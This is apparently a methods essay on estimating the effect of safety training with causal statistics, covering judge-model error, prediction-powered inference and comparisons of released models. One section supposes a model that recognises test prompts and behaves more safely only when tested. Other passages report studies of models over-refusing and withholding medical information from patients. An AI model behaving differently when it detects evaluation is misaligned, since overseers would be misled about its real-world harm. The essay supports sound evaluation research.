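Suppose developers give more safety training to riskier base models. Let U be the riskiness of the base model, D the amount of safety training and Y a harm score:

D = U + V

Y = θD + U + ε

U, V and ε are independent normal variables with variance 1. Nobody recorded U, but a judge model scores each base model's riskiness as M = U + e. The score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from U, so a reliability of 0.8 means the error e has variance 0.25.

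1. Without adjustment, the bias in θ is Cov(D, U)/Var(D) = 1/2.
2. Among runs with the same judged score, U still varies, with a variance of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The variance of D among these runs is 0.2 + 1 = 1.2.
3. After adjustment for M, the bias is therefore 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17.

A third of the original bias remains, however large the sample. This calculation assumes that E[Y | M] and E[D | M] are known exactly, so a better learner would not help. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.01, and a typical 95% interval extends from 0.15 to 0.19 above the true effect. Even a reliability of 0.95 would leave a bias of about 0.05.

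Yes-or-no labels cause the same problem. In the invented log of 1,000 prompts, the router sent most risky prompts to the safety-trained model, and the true average effect on harmful answers was −5.5 points. Suppose a judge labels each prompt as risky or not, and is equally accurate on both kinds.

| Accuracy of the judge | Estimated effect after adjustment |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | +2.6 points |
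| 90% | −1.7 points |
| 95% | −3.3 points |
| 99% | −5.0 points |
| 100% | −5.5 points |

Adjusting for labels from a judge model that is right 90% of the time removes only about half of the bias. Most of the prompts it mislabels as ordinary went to the safety-trained model, which makes that model look worse on the prompts labeled ordinary.

Asking the judge several times helps most when its errors are independent. Averaging four ratings with independent errors would reduce the bias in the first example from 0.17 to 0.06. But *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated ratings by a language model are correlated. If the ratings share half of their error variance, averaging more of them cannot bring the bias below 0.10.

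An inaccurate score is enough when the treatment adds no information about the confounder beyond what the score already gives. *A proxy-based approach for unmeasured confounding in electronic health records research* (2025) shows that the bias is small in this case. If a router used a judge's score to choose the model, that score is the right covariate, even if it measures risk poorly. Rescoring the prompts later with a better judge and adjusting for the new score instead would bring the bias back.

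### Why small error rates matter in large samples

Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, studied linear regressions in which a model supplies some of the variables. They found that when measurement error and sampling error are of similar size, the usual confidence interval has the right width but the wrong centre. For yes-or-no labels, the severity depends on

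κ = √n × false-positive rate

where the false-positive rate is the share of all units that the model wrongly labels "yes". A fixed error rate therefore does more damage to the confidence interval as the sample grows.

The simulation had 25,000 observations, a true effect of 2 and a classifier that was wrong 1.2% of the time. The 95% intervals contained the true effect in only about 5% of simulations. If the classifier is wrong equally often on both labels, the estimate is about 2.4% too small, but that bias is about 3.5 standard errors, large enough for most of the intervals to miss the true effect.

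Battaglia and colleagues correct the estimate by measuring the false-positive rate on a small human-labelled sample, calculating the resulting bias, and subtracting it. With 1,000 human labels, coverage rose to nearly 95%, and the intervals were much narrower than those from the human-labelled data alone.

They also applied the correction to about 1.27 million American job postings, which a language model had labelled as remote or not. The model disagreed with human labels on only 1.8% of test postings, but κ was about 11. Within occupations, the correction raised the average size of the association between remote work and log wages from 0.226 to 0.337. Only 17% of the uncorrected estimates fell inside the corrected intervals.

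In these examples the mislabelled variable is the one of interest. Battaglia and colleagues show that mislabelling one variable also biases the estimated effect of any correctly measured variable correlated with it. The treatment is such a variable when a judge model labels a confounder. Their formulas assume that the labelling errors are unrelated to the correctly measured variables, so the formulas would not hold if safety training changed how often the judge was wrong.

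### Treating the measurement as a nuisance function

A researcher who trains the measuring model can treat its training error like the error in any other nuisance function. Escanciano and Pérez-Izquierdo (2023) derive the orthogonal score for this case in *Automatic Locally Robust GMM with Machine-Learning-Generated Regressors*. They call a covariate estimated in an earlier step a generated regressor.

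Suppose a model g predicts a human risk label L from a text Z, and the researcher adjusts for the prediction g(Z). An error in g then affects the estimate in two ways. It changes the covariate at which the researcher evaluates the nuisance functions, and it changes the nuisance functions themselves, because a learner fits them to that covariate. The residual-on-residual score already removes the second effect, but not the first. The new score therefore adds a correction:

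residual-on-residual score + α(Z)(L − g(Z))

The function α measures how strongly an error in g at Z would shift the score. A learner can estimate α the same way it estimates the weights in automatic debiasing. The correction is zero if g(Z) captures everything in the text that helps predict the treatment or the outcome. It is negligible if the sample used to train g is much larger than the one used to estimate the effect.

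In one simulation, the generated regressor was an estimated propensity. With 100 observations, the extra term removed about 85% of ordinary DML's bias. In another, the generated regressor was the residual from a first regression. As the sample grew, the corrected estimator's bias fell, but ordinary DML's bias remained sizeable.

This method removes the error from estimating g with limited data, but not the error that would remain with unlimited data. In the example with a reliability of 0.8, the best possible prediction of U from the judged score M is 0.8M. Adjusting for 0.8M is the same as adjusting for M, so the bias is still 0.17. If the researcher uses a ready-made judge instead of training one, there is no first-step estimation error to correct, so all of the bias would remain even with unlimited data.

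The risk is also different when a model's outputs only help to fit the nuisance functions. In the eBay study by Engh and Aronow, the original listing remained the covariate, so a bad output could make the nuisance predictions worse but could not remove a confounder from the data.

### When the confounder survives only in text

Sometimes the true confounders are available for old data but not for new cases. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical chatbot. Its developers have full patient records for training, but a user supplies only a description of symptoms. The aim is to estimate the average treatment effect among people who would write that description.

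Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same description T = t gives a biased answer if doctors also used information that is missing from it. With g for the outcome regression on the full record X, the bias is

{ E[g(1, X) | D=1, T=t] − E[g(1, X) | T=t] } − { E[g(0, X) | D=0, T=t] − E[g(0, X) | T=t] }

Each bracket measures how far the patients in one treatment group differ from all patients with that description. In the invented log, suppose the text contains no information about whether a prompt is risky. The brackets are 8.2 − 5.5 = 2.7 and 5.6 − 11 = −5.4. The bias is the difference between them, 8.1 points, which equals the gap between the unadjusted estimate of +2.6 and the true effect of −5.5.

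Ma and colleagues avoid this bias in three steps. They use the full records to compute a doubly robust effect estimate for each patient, have a language model write a description such a patient might give, and then predict the effect estimates from those descriptions. The adjustment uses the real confounders, and the text only determines which patients to average over.

An AI developer could do the same if experts had classified one month of prompts by risk but later logs contained only the text. The method helps only if someone once recorded the true confounder and the generated descriptions resemble those that real users write.

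### Judging the outcome

Errors in the outcome do not always bias a comparison. If they are purely random and average zero for both treatments, they only make the estimate less precise. Yes-or-no grades need more care, because a judge has two error rates. Its sensitivity q₁ is the share of true "yes" cases that it labels "yes", and its specificity q₀ is the share of true "no" cases that it labels "no". If the true rate is p, then

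judged rate = q₁p + (1 − q₀)(1 − p)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates this with a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. A model that is right 50% of the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. Because the judge's scores overstate the weaker model's accuracy and understate the stronger one's, the measured difference is 24 points instead of 40.

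*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) distinguishes two cases. If the judge has the same error rates for treated and untreated outputs, every effect shrinks by the same factor, q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0.6 in this example, so the judge still ranks the models correctly. If the error rates depend on the treatment, the effects are no longer all distorted by the same factor, and adding more test tasks does not remove the distortion.

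Safety training could easily change a judge's error rates, because it changes how answers are written. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful both before and after training, so the training has no effect. But the trained model adds warnings to its answers, so the judge misses more of the harmful ones.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | True harm rate | Judged harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 95% | 10% | 13.5% |
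| After training | 60% | 99% | 10% | 6.9% |

The judged rate falls by 6.6 points. This false effect would stay the same even with random assignment, perfect nuisance functions and unlimited data, because DML correctly estimates the effect of the training on the judge's verdicts.

Checking the judge's average error across both models can miss the problem. In this example, the judge overstates harm by 3.5 points before training and understates it by 3.1 afterwards, so the average error is close to zero. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) makes the same point about language models that stand in for survey respondents. If the errors average +δ/2 in one group and −δ/2 in another of equal size, they cancel overall but shift the estimated difference between the groups by δ.

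Error rates measured on one model may also be wrong for another. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories (records of an agent's steps) it reads, so they cannot in general be carried over between agents. In this example, using sensitivity and specificity measured only before the training to correct both rates would increase the estimated drop from 6.6 to 7.8 points.

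### Judging the treatment

A judge can also decide which units count as treated. Random errors in its decisions usually pull the estimated effect towards zero, because each group contains some members of the other. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) reanalysed more than half a million speeches in the German parliament. A model had estimated how closely the language of each speech resembled that of women or men. Correcting for errors in these estimates with an instrumental variable increased the estimated effect of language style on most kinds of reaction from other members by 50% to 100%.

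Measurement errors that depend on the outcome can make an effect appear where there is none. *RAW* (2026) uses a language model to label refusals and studies how they affect whether users continue with a chatbot. It calculates what share of these labels would have to be false to account for the results. For the seven statistically significant effects, the thresholds were between 24% and 51%, which is 2.1 to 7.6 times the rate at which a second judge disagreed with the refusal labels. This is fairly reassuring, but disagreement between two judges understates their errors if both make the same mistakes.

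### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels to measure and remove a judge's average error. Its simplest version estimates a model's harm rate as

average judge label on all answers + average of (human label − judge label) on the human-labelled answers

The second part corrects the first, so the judge can be biased in any way as long as people label a random sample of the answers.

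This is a special case of the AIPW score, with human labelling in the role of the treatment. Let R = 1 if a person labels an answer, π the probability of this, and J the judge's label. Let μ(X, J) be a prediction of the human label Y from the covariates and the judge's label. The score for a harm rate θ is

μ(X, J) + (R/π)(Y − μ(X, J)) − θ

A researcher who chooses at random which answers people label knows exactly the probability π that each answer is labeled. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the judge is, though a worse judge makes it less precise. No other use of DML in AI evaluation meets the method's assumptions so easily.

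Suppose the developer in the example above has 10,000 judged answers from each version of the model, and people label a random 500 of each.

| Labels used | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | −6.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Human only | 0 | 1.9 points |
| Judge and human | 0 | 1.5 points |

The judge's labels alone give a precise but wrong estimate. Combining them with the human labels gives an estimate that is correct on average and as precise as one from about 850 human labels per model, rather than 500. The gain is modest, and Frauen and colleagues leave open how large such gains are in practice. A judge that agreed with people more often would save more human labels.

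The people must label answers from both versions. If they labelled only answers from before training, the correction would subtract 3.5 points from both rates, and the false effect of −6.6 would remain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates judge errors, including favouritism towards one group. On real judge data, its PPI-corrected tests kept false positives at the intended rate.

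The labelling probability can vary between answers. The developer could have people label 20% of the answers that the judge flags as harmful and 2% of the rest, with weights of 5 and 50. After the training, however, people would find only about eight of the harmful answers that the judge missed, and each would count as 50. Labelling too few of the unflagged answers makes the estimate unstable, which is a particular problem when the main worry is that the judge misses harm.

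The correction makes the estimate match the one we would get if the human graders had graded every answer. If warnings reassure the human graders as well as the judge, the corrected estimate has the same bias as the human grades.

### When the score depends on a trained predictor

In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the target is an average of the real outcomes, and the predictions only improve precision. *Locally Robust Inference with Outcomes Predicted by Machine Learning* (Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas, 2026) studies targets defined by the prediction function itself, such as the effect of a treatment on a predicted outcome. It shows that cross-fitting alone does not remove the first-order effect of errors in that function.

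For the partially linear model, their score adds a weighted prediction error to the usual residual score. If the predictor uses an answer A that includes all the covariates X, the weight is

E[D | A] − E[D | X]

The more an answer reveals about which of the two models wrote it, beyond what the covariates reveal, the more an error in the predictor can distort the comparison between the models. If the predictor also takes the treatment and the covariates as inputs and is flexible enough, the predicted outcome drops out of the score and only the real outcome remains.

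When people have labelled only some of the answers, the correction uses only those answers. Interpreting the result as an effect on real harm then requires further assumptions. One is surrogacy, which here means that the model affects harm only through the predictor's inputs. This is more plausible when the input is the whole answer than when it is only a few features of the answer.

### When the human labels are not a random sample

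Often the researcher does not control who labels what. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, consider raters who differ from a system's real users, or who skip disturbing content. They prompt a judge to rate each answer as a person with given characteristics would, and use these persona ratings to help predict human ratings. Their estimate is the average prediction in the target population plus a weighted average of the prediction errors among the available human ratings. The weight is

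(how common this kind of rater and answer is in the target population, relative to the sample) / (probability that the rater completes the rating)

A learner has to estimate these weights because they aren't set by randomization, and the product of the errors in the weights and the errors in the predictions again has to be small.

They tested the method on three datasets. The first was fully simulated. The second used real conversations from the PRISM dataset, but GPT-5 generated the "human" ratings. The third, DICES, had 300 conversations with 25 ratings each from real people. The experiment mostly created the persona ratings by adding errors to these human ratings. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true average rating at different levels of sampling bias and persona quality. PPI++ and RePPI are refinements of PPI.

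| Method | Simulated | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings only | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Persona ratings only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated as a ratio | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

PPI++ and RePPI fail here because they assume that rated and unrated answers come from the same population and that labels are missing completely at random, meaning that whether a rating exists does not depend on the rater or the answer. The last two rows use the same formula, but only the last estimates the weights directly, as in automatic debiasing. This raised coverage on DICES from 32% to 86%, so a doubly robust formula is not enough when the weights are hard to learn. Choosing answers at random for human labelling is far safer when possible.

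Guerdan and colleagues also tried real language models as judges on DICES. Judges whose ratings correlated more strongly with people's gave better coverage, but even GPT-5's correlation was only 0.43. All of these results assume that a given kind of rater would rate a given kind of answer the same in both populations.

### When the model recognises the test

Human labels cannot correct an outcome that the test has changed. Suppose a safety-trained version of a model and another version both give harmful answers to 10% of risky prompts in real use. The safety-trained version recognises half of the test prompts as tests and answers all of those safely, while the other version recognises none. The harm rate on the test is then 5% for the safety-trained version and 10% for the other, even if humans label every answer correctly.

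Even if the judge and the human graders label every answer correctly, PPI will still report a drop of 5 points with a narrow interval, because the model answers differently when it recognises the test. Reweighting the test prompts to match the topics of real ones doesn't help if the model recognises the test by something else, such as its formatting. The developer has to sample answers from real use, and can then estimate the harm rate without this bias by combining the judge's labels with human labels for a random sample of those answers.

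## Can the effect of safety training be estimated from models that already exist?

With accurate labels on answers from real use, a developer can measure how two finished models differ. To learn whether a training method caused the difference, the developer has to compare training runs, and two models provide only two runs. The effect to estimate is the one König and colleagues define for a particular training recipe, which is the expected outcome with a change minus the expected outcome without it. The recipe covers everything the developer controls, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds. Both expectations are averages over whatever still varies when the developer repeats the run.

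The ideal experiment for estimating the effect of safety training is too expensive at the scale of leading models. The cheaper alternative is to use models that other people have already trained as the data. König and colleagues call this the observational approach, and they remark that researchers using it have made surprisingly little use of causal adjustment methods.

### What the record of released models leaves out

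To use DML, a researcher needs one row per training run, containing the outcome, the safety training and the confounders. The outcome is easy to measure, because anyone with access to a model can prompt it. But developers often keep the safety training and the confounders secret. Developers of proprietary models routinely withhold even the parameter count, and many developers of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) do not publish the mix of pretraining data.

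The safety training itself is just as poorly documented. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how safety data causes needless refusals, compares several officially released instruction-tuned models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Its alignment data is undisclosed, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it had little safety training or training that worked badly. The study's main experiments therefore start from base models, which have had only pretraining, and train them on known data.

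Release date is a confounder that researchers can observe. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 270 harmful instructions to 72 models, each controlling a simulated hospital robot. Among the open-weight models, size and release date were the main predictors of safety. Suppose that improvements other than safety training lower harm by 4 points a year, and that heavily safety-trained models are on average 18 months newer than the others. A comparison that ignores release date would then overstate the effect of safety training by 6 points.

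Adjusting for release date helps only if some models had a lot of safety training and others had little, among both old and new models. Release date can also be a post-treatment covariate, since a developer may postpone a release to do more safety training. Adjusting for the date pretraining began would be safer, but developers publish that date less often.

König and colleagues describe how one group of researchers dealt with a related problem, the tuning of newer models towards benchmark tasks. The group fine-tuned every model on the relevant tasks before comparing them. This evens out the preparation, but the comparison then measures how well each model adapts instead of how capable pretraining made it. Giving every released model the same extra safety training would change the comparison in the same way.

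Decisions about which models to release can also bias the comparison. König and colleagues cite evidence that some companies test many variants privately and publish the best score. A safety threshold for release would have a similar effect. Suppose that without safety training, half of all runs produce models with a harm rate of 20% and half produce models with a rate of 8%, and that safety training halves both rates. Safety training then lowers the harm rate by an average of 7 percentage points. If companies release only models with a rate of 10% or less, they release all the safety-trained models, which average 7%, but only the untrained models with a rate of 8%. Among released models, safety training appears to lower the harm rate by only 1 percentage point. Covariates recorded for the released models can't replace the missing data on unreleased ones.

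Even an unbiased average may not apply to the model a developer cares about, because the same training can have different effects in different model families (groups of models that share central parts of their recipe). Suppose safety training lowers harm by 12 points in family A and by 2 points in family B. Each family has 12 models, of which 6 are safety-trained in A and 11 in B. The average effect is −7 points, but the residual-on-residual score gives more weight to the family in which treatment varies more, so it converges to about −9.7. A developer of family B who relied on either number would expect far too large a reduction in harm. Estimating a separate effect for each family avoids this, but it leaves only one model without safety training for comparison in B.

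### More prompts or more models?

A benchmark can easily produce a large table from a few models. Twenty models that each answer 3,000 prompts give 60,000 rows. Answers from the same model resemble each other, though, because they all depend on the same training run. Statisticians measure this resemblance by the intra-model correlation ρ, the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between models. With m prompts per model, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision is

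effective sample size = total rows / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, the 60,000 rows carry about as much information as 200 independent observations. The next table also gives the standard error of the difference in harm rates, assuming half of the models are safety-trained and the average harm rate is 10%.

| Models | Prompts per model | Rows | Effective observations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
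| 20 | 30 | 600 | 154 | 4.8 points |
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 194 | 4.3 points |
| 20 | 3,000 | 60,000 | 199 | 4.2 points |
| 20 | 30,000 | 600,000 | 200 | 4.2 points |
| 40 | 300 | 12,000 | 388 | 3.0 points |

Beyond a few hundred prompts per model, adding more barely reduces the standard error. A researcher who treated all 60,000 rows as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.24 points instead of 4.2. If safety training had no effect, that researcher would still find a statistically significant effect about 91% of the time.

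Even 200 is generous, because it describes the precision of an average, while the treatment takes only 20 values, one per model. An estimate of how safety training depends on size, date or developer can therefore use only 20 data points.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses more than 7.1 million responses from 21 open-weight models, which would be worth about 210 independent observations if ρ = 0.1. It reports almost no correlation between how often a model refuses harmless prompts and how often it complies with harmful ones (r = −0.03), and concludes that a model's refusal rate is essentially uninformative about its vulnerability. But with 21 models, a 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

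They also report that refusal behaviour is more stable within model families than between them, and suggest that post-training matters more than architecture. But when they compared several generations of Llama and Qwen models, the two families did not differ significantly in refusing harmless prompts (p = 0.07) or in harmful compliance (p = 0.14). Even a significant difference would not identify the cause, because the families also differ in developer, pretraining data and architecture.

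The most direct test of the amount of safety training used even fewer models. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. Before the main data collection, Gringras used public information to rank six models by the intensity of their safety training, and predicted that the more heavily trained models would show a larger gap between what they tell patients and what they tell doctors. Gringras collected 3,600 responses but excluded one model from this test because many of its answers were empty, which left five data points.

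The rank correlation between safety training and the gap was 0.10, with a 90% interval from −0.79 to 0.85. It would have been significant only if the five gaps had followed the predicted order exactly or with one pair of neighbours swapped. The result therefore provides very little evidence about whether safety training causes such withholding. A formal test for the absence of a relationship was also inconclusive.

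The results also depended on the choice of judge. In the main analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 scored all the answers, including its own, and had the largest gap (0.65 on a five-level scale of harmful omissions). With an independent judge, its gap was 0.06, and most of the overall difference came from Llama 4, which had a gap of 0.83 and which Gringras had ranked lowest for safety training. If the model ranked lowest for safety training has the largest gap, the rank correlation between safety training and gap size across five models cannot be above zero.

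### Cross-fitting with twenty training runs

Suppose the researcher assigns the 60,000 rows to folds at random, and the covariates include each model's parameter count and release date, which together identify the model. Since every model has rows in every fold, a flexible learner can memorize whether each model had safety training and how harmful its answers are. The treatment residuals are then close to zero, and the estimate is mostly noise. To prevent this, all the rows from one training run have to go into the same fold.

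Cross-fitting often has to keep a whole model family in the same fold, because models fine-tuned from the same base share the peculiarities of its pretraining run. If one is in the training folds and another is held out, the learner's prediction for the held-out model contains some of that model's own noise, which cross-fitting is supposed to prevent. The standard errors also have to account for this dependence, because 20 models from five families may amount to little more than five independent units.

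If families differ in ways that affect both safety training and harm, the researcher needs to adjust for family. Splitting by family makes this difficult, because a learner fitted without any data from a family cannot estimate that family's typical harm rate. The usual solution is to compare models only with others in their own family, which requires families that contain models with and without safety training.

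Errors in the nuisance functions could also bias the estimate. With 20 units, the n^(−1/4) benchmark for these errors is about 0.47, measured relative to the unpredictable variation in treatment and outcome. Errors of that size in both functions could cause a bias of about 0.22 in the same units, which is as large as the standard error.

Reaching 0.47 is hard anyway. With five folds, each learner is fitted on 16 runs. Suppose that the true relationship is linear and that the covariates are normally distributed, which are ideal conditions for least squares. Its typical error in predicting the expected outcome of a new run is then:

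- 0.38 with one covariate
- 0.49 with two
- 0.81 with five

Two covariates are already too many, and a serious study should include at least size, date, developer and some description of the pretraining data. Lasso does not solve this problem. If two of 1,000 features mattered, its error would be around 0.9, ignoring constants. The theory behind DML's confidence intervals also applies to large samples, so it offers little assurance at n = 20 even when the benchmark is met.

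### How much do models differ after the same safety training?

The correlation of 0.1 was only an assumption. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much models vary when their safety training is the same. They started with 75 base models, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets ("data recipes"). They gave each base model the same safety training twice, changing only the random order of the examples, which produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. Every model answered the same set of about 3,200 harmful prompts 20 times, and a judge model labelled the refusals.

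Chang and colleagues divided the variation in the models' average non-refusal rates into three parts.

| Source of variation | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Random seed of the safety training | 19% | 11% to 37% |

None of this variation can be an effect of safety training, since all 150 models had the same kind and amount. About half of it would remain unexplained even if every developer published all its pretraining data, because two runs on identical data still produce different models. However, the intervals are wide, and larger models may vary less.

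Differences between base models are big enough to reverse conclusions. When Chang and colleagues compared two data recipes using one model from each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases. Estimating a recipe's average from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the differences between recipes. Using three base models reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

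These figures imply an intra-model correlation of roughly 0.01, much lower than the 0.1 in the earlier example. The 60,000 rows would carry about as much information as 2,000 independent observations, though still from only 20 runs. But these models share an architecture and a safety-training recipe, and released models differ far more from one another. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, the rate of refusing harmless prompts ranged from 0.26% to 40.7% on one benchmark, so a correlation of 0.1 or more is plausible for released models.

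The pattern of refusals across prompts was even more specific to the run than the average refusal rate. Chang and colleagues used it to pair the two safety-trained copies of each of 75 base models, and every match was correct. With 50 randomly selected prompts, they were still right 98% of the time. Covariates that included such patterns would therefore identify the run, and overlap would fail.

Repeating a run with the same seed did not reproduce the model either. After safety training, two same-seed runs had refusal patterns that correlated at 0.84, compared with 0.81 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for copies of one base model. Small differences in the order of the hardware's calculations are enough to produce a different model. So even for a single, fully specified recipe, the effect is an average over many possible models, and comparing one run with the change to one without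 it gives only a noisy estimate.

### Comparing models built on the same base

Chang and colleagues estimate that about 81% of the variation comes from the data recipe and the base model. Comparing two models built on the same base removes that part. With ten safety-trained models and ten others, all from unrelated bases, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points. If each safety-trained model were instead paired with another model from its own base, the standard error would fall to about 0.9, assuming the training has the same effect on every base. Getting the same precision from unrelated models would take about five times as many.

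Many developers publicly release a base model together with an instruction-tuned version. Comparing the two holds pretraining fixed, but it does not isolate the effect of safety training, because the training that separates them also teaches the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and solve problems.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, which studies how two training methods change the internal directions that a model uses for sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and for getting stuck in repetition. The methods are supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In public pairs of models, the choice of method is confounded with the data, the length of training and details of the software.

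Wang and colleagues trained their own models from one Llama-3.1-8B base, keeping the behaviour studied, the construction of the data and the test cases fixed. On a scale where 1 means that the internal directions did not move, preference optimisation scored 0.94 on average and supervised fine-tuning 0.75. They can attribute this difference to the training method with much more confidence than they could from public pairs of models. However, the results all come from one base model, so they may not hold for other model families.

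Some developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of post-training, so researchers can compare models stage by stage. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about life in 16 countries. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of sensitive questions and 12.4% of harmless ones. In OLMo-3 and Tulu-3, the two families with published stages, the gap between these rates grew from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation, and again after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

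These comparisons hold the base model fixed, so they are stronger evidence than a ranking of unrelated models. It is less clear whether safety data caused each increase. Chang and colleagues mention that the reinforcement-learning stages of OLMo 2, an earlier model in one of these families, add no safety data. If the same is true of the newer models, the last increase must be a side effect of other training.

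*The Alignment Veto* also concludes that model size does not predict the gap, based on a correlation of 0.17 across 17 models. This is weak evidence for ruling out size, since the 95% interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.60.

Comparing a pair of models works better when the models differ in fewer ways. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 models specialised for medicine with the general models they were built on, and found no significant overall improvement in safety. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI made a more controlled comparison, changing only the style of safety training.

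Even then, a single pair of models cannot show how much of the difference between them is due to chance. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, two copies of one base model that differed only in the post-training seed typically ended up about 3 points apart, the same size as the gap that human reviewers found between OpenAI's two models. Larger models with more elaborate training may well vary less from run to run, so this comparison does not show that OpenAI's result was noise. Training each version several times would show how much of the gap is due to chance, which testing on more prompts cannot do.

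### Applications of DML to training runs

No published study appears to have used DML to estimate the effect of safety training across released models. In the closest work, *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose the training data themselves and used DML to find the best mixture of fine-tuning data from five domains: coding, instruction following, mathematics, knowledge, and safety. Their units were 512 training runs of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B.

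For each run, they did the following:

1. They drew a pool of candidate examples and summarised it with three scores, for how predictable the text is, how complex its reasoning is and how well it is written. These are the covariates X.
2. They chose the share of each domain at random, without looking at the pool. The treatment Z is the logarithm of these shares.
3. They drew 100,000 examples from the pool in those proportions, fine-tuned the model on them and recorded its average score Y on tests of six abilities, one of which was safety.

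They then fitted the model

E[Y | X, Z] ≈ g(X) + θ(X)·Z

with cross-fitting, using boosted trees for the nuisance functions and a causal forest, a method based on decision trees, for the effects θ(X). These effects can vary with the quality of the pool.

This design avoids most of the problems of released models. The covariates describe the data before training starts, so the treatment cannot change them. Unconfoundedness holds by construction because the mixtures are random. With 512 units, the n^(−1/4) benchmark is 0.21, and there are only three covariates.

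Because of the same features, the study does not test whether DML can remove confounding. The mixture was already unrelated to the quality of the pool, although Tang and colleagues say that the method separates the effect of one from the other. The expected treatment given the covariates is a constant that follows from the sampling rule, so the boosted trees that predict it can only fit noise. Any benefit from DML here probably comes from reducing noise in the outcome, as in the study that used it to choose instructions for prompts.

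Tang and colleagues used the fitted effects to pick a mixture of 800,000 examples for a model with 7 billion parameters, and the gains were modest. On the kinds of test used for fitting, the better of their two versions scored 62.3, compared with 60.0 for equal shares. A variant without the orthogonal step scored 59.7, and one without covariates scored 61.3. But on benchmarks held back from the fitting, equal shares did better, at 49.6 against 48.0. Tang and colleagues report one score per method at each data size, so some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

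The estimates were also sensitive to the choice of learners. Tang and colleagues ranked many combinations by how well the resulting effects explained the remaining variation in the outcome. The best combination scored 0.17, and the fifth-best scored below zero. Picking the top scorer from many combinations tends to overstate how good it is.

The main limitation for safety training is the outcome measure, an average over six abilities that combines any reduction in harmful answers with any loss in mathematics or coding. In the fitted model, adding safety data lowered this average when the pool was of poor quality, and lowered it less when the quality was moderate. A developer could use the same 512 runs to estimate the effect on harmful answers alone. Applying that estimate to a much larger model would still require assuming that the effect does not change with scale.

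A larger sample of existing models is available for questions about ability. In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,500 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They treated the base model as a common cause of all the scores and found that they had to control for it carefully. They used a method other than DML to look for a few hidden abilities behind the scores and the causal order among them. They found a causal chain from general problem-solving through instruction following to mathematics.

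For 1,500 independent units, the n^(−1/4) benchmark would be 0.16, which a simple learner with a few covariates could meet. But models fine-tuned from the same base are not independent, so the effective sample size is smaller. To study safety training with such a collection, a researcher would also have to measure harmful answers from every model and find out what safety training each one had received.

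## Which study designs work when training changes the covariates?

Even with a large, well-documented collection of models, a researcher would have to decide how to handle refusal rates, answer lengths and other variables that safety training changes. Several designs can do this, but they do not all estimate the same quantity. The earlier example with a hidden disposition is a useful test of these designs. In that example, a coin toss decided which runs got safety training, the training made models more cautious, and its total effect on harm was −0.7. Adjusting for the finished model's caution gave an estimate of +0.3.

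### Measuring the covariate before training

The simplest remedy is to measure the same variable earlier. If the unit is a training run, the developer can test the checkpoint just before safety training begins. If the unit is a prompt, the developer can compute every covariate from the prompt alone. The length of a third model's answer to the prompt is also a safe covariate, because the choice between models A and B cannot affect it.

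Suppose that a checkpoint's caution before safety training is M₀ = U + e, where U is the hidden disposition and e is noise, and that the training adds 1. Suppose also that the developer, instead of tossing a coin, now gives safety training to 80% of the models whose caution is below average and to 20% of the others.

| Covariate | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| None | +0.65 |
| Caution after training | +0.30 |
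| Caution before training | −0.70 |

The unadjusted comparison is wrong because the models chosen for training were more harmful to begin with. Adjusting for caution measured before training gives the total effect, because that measurement reflects only the initial difference. Caution measured after training also reflects the effect of the training.

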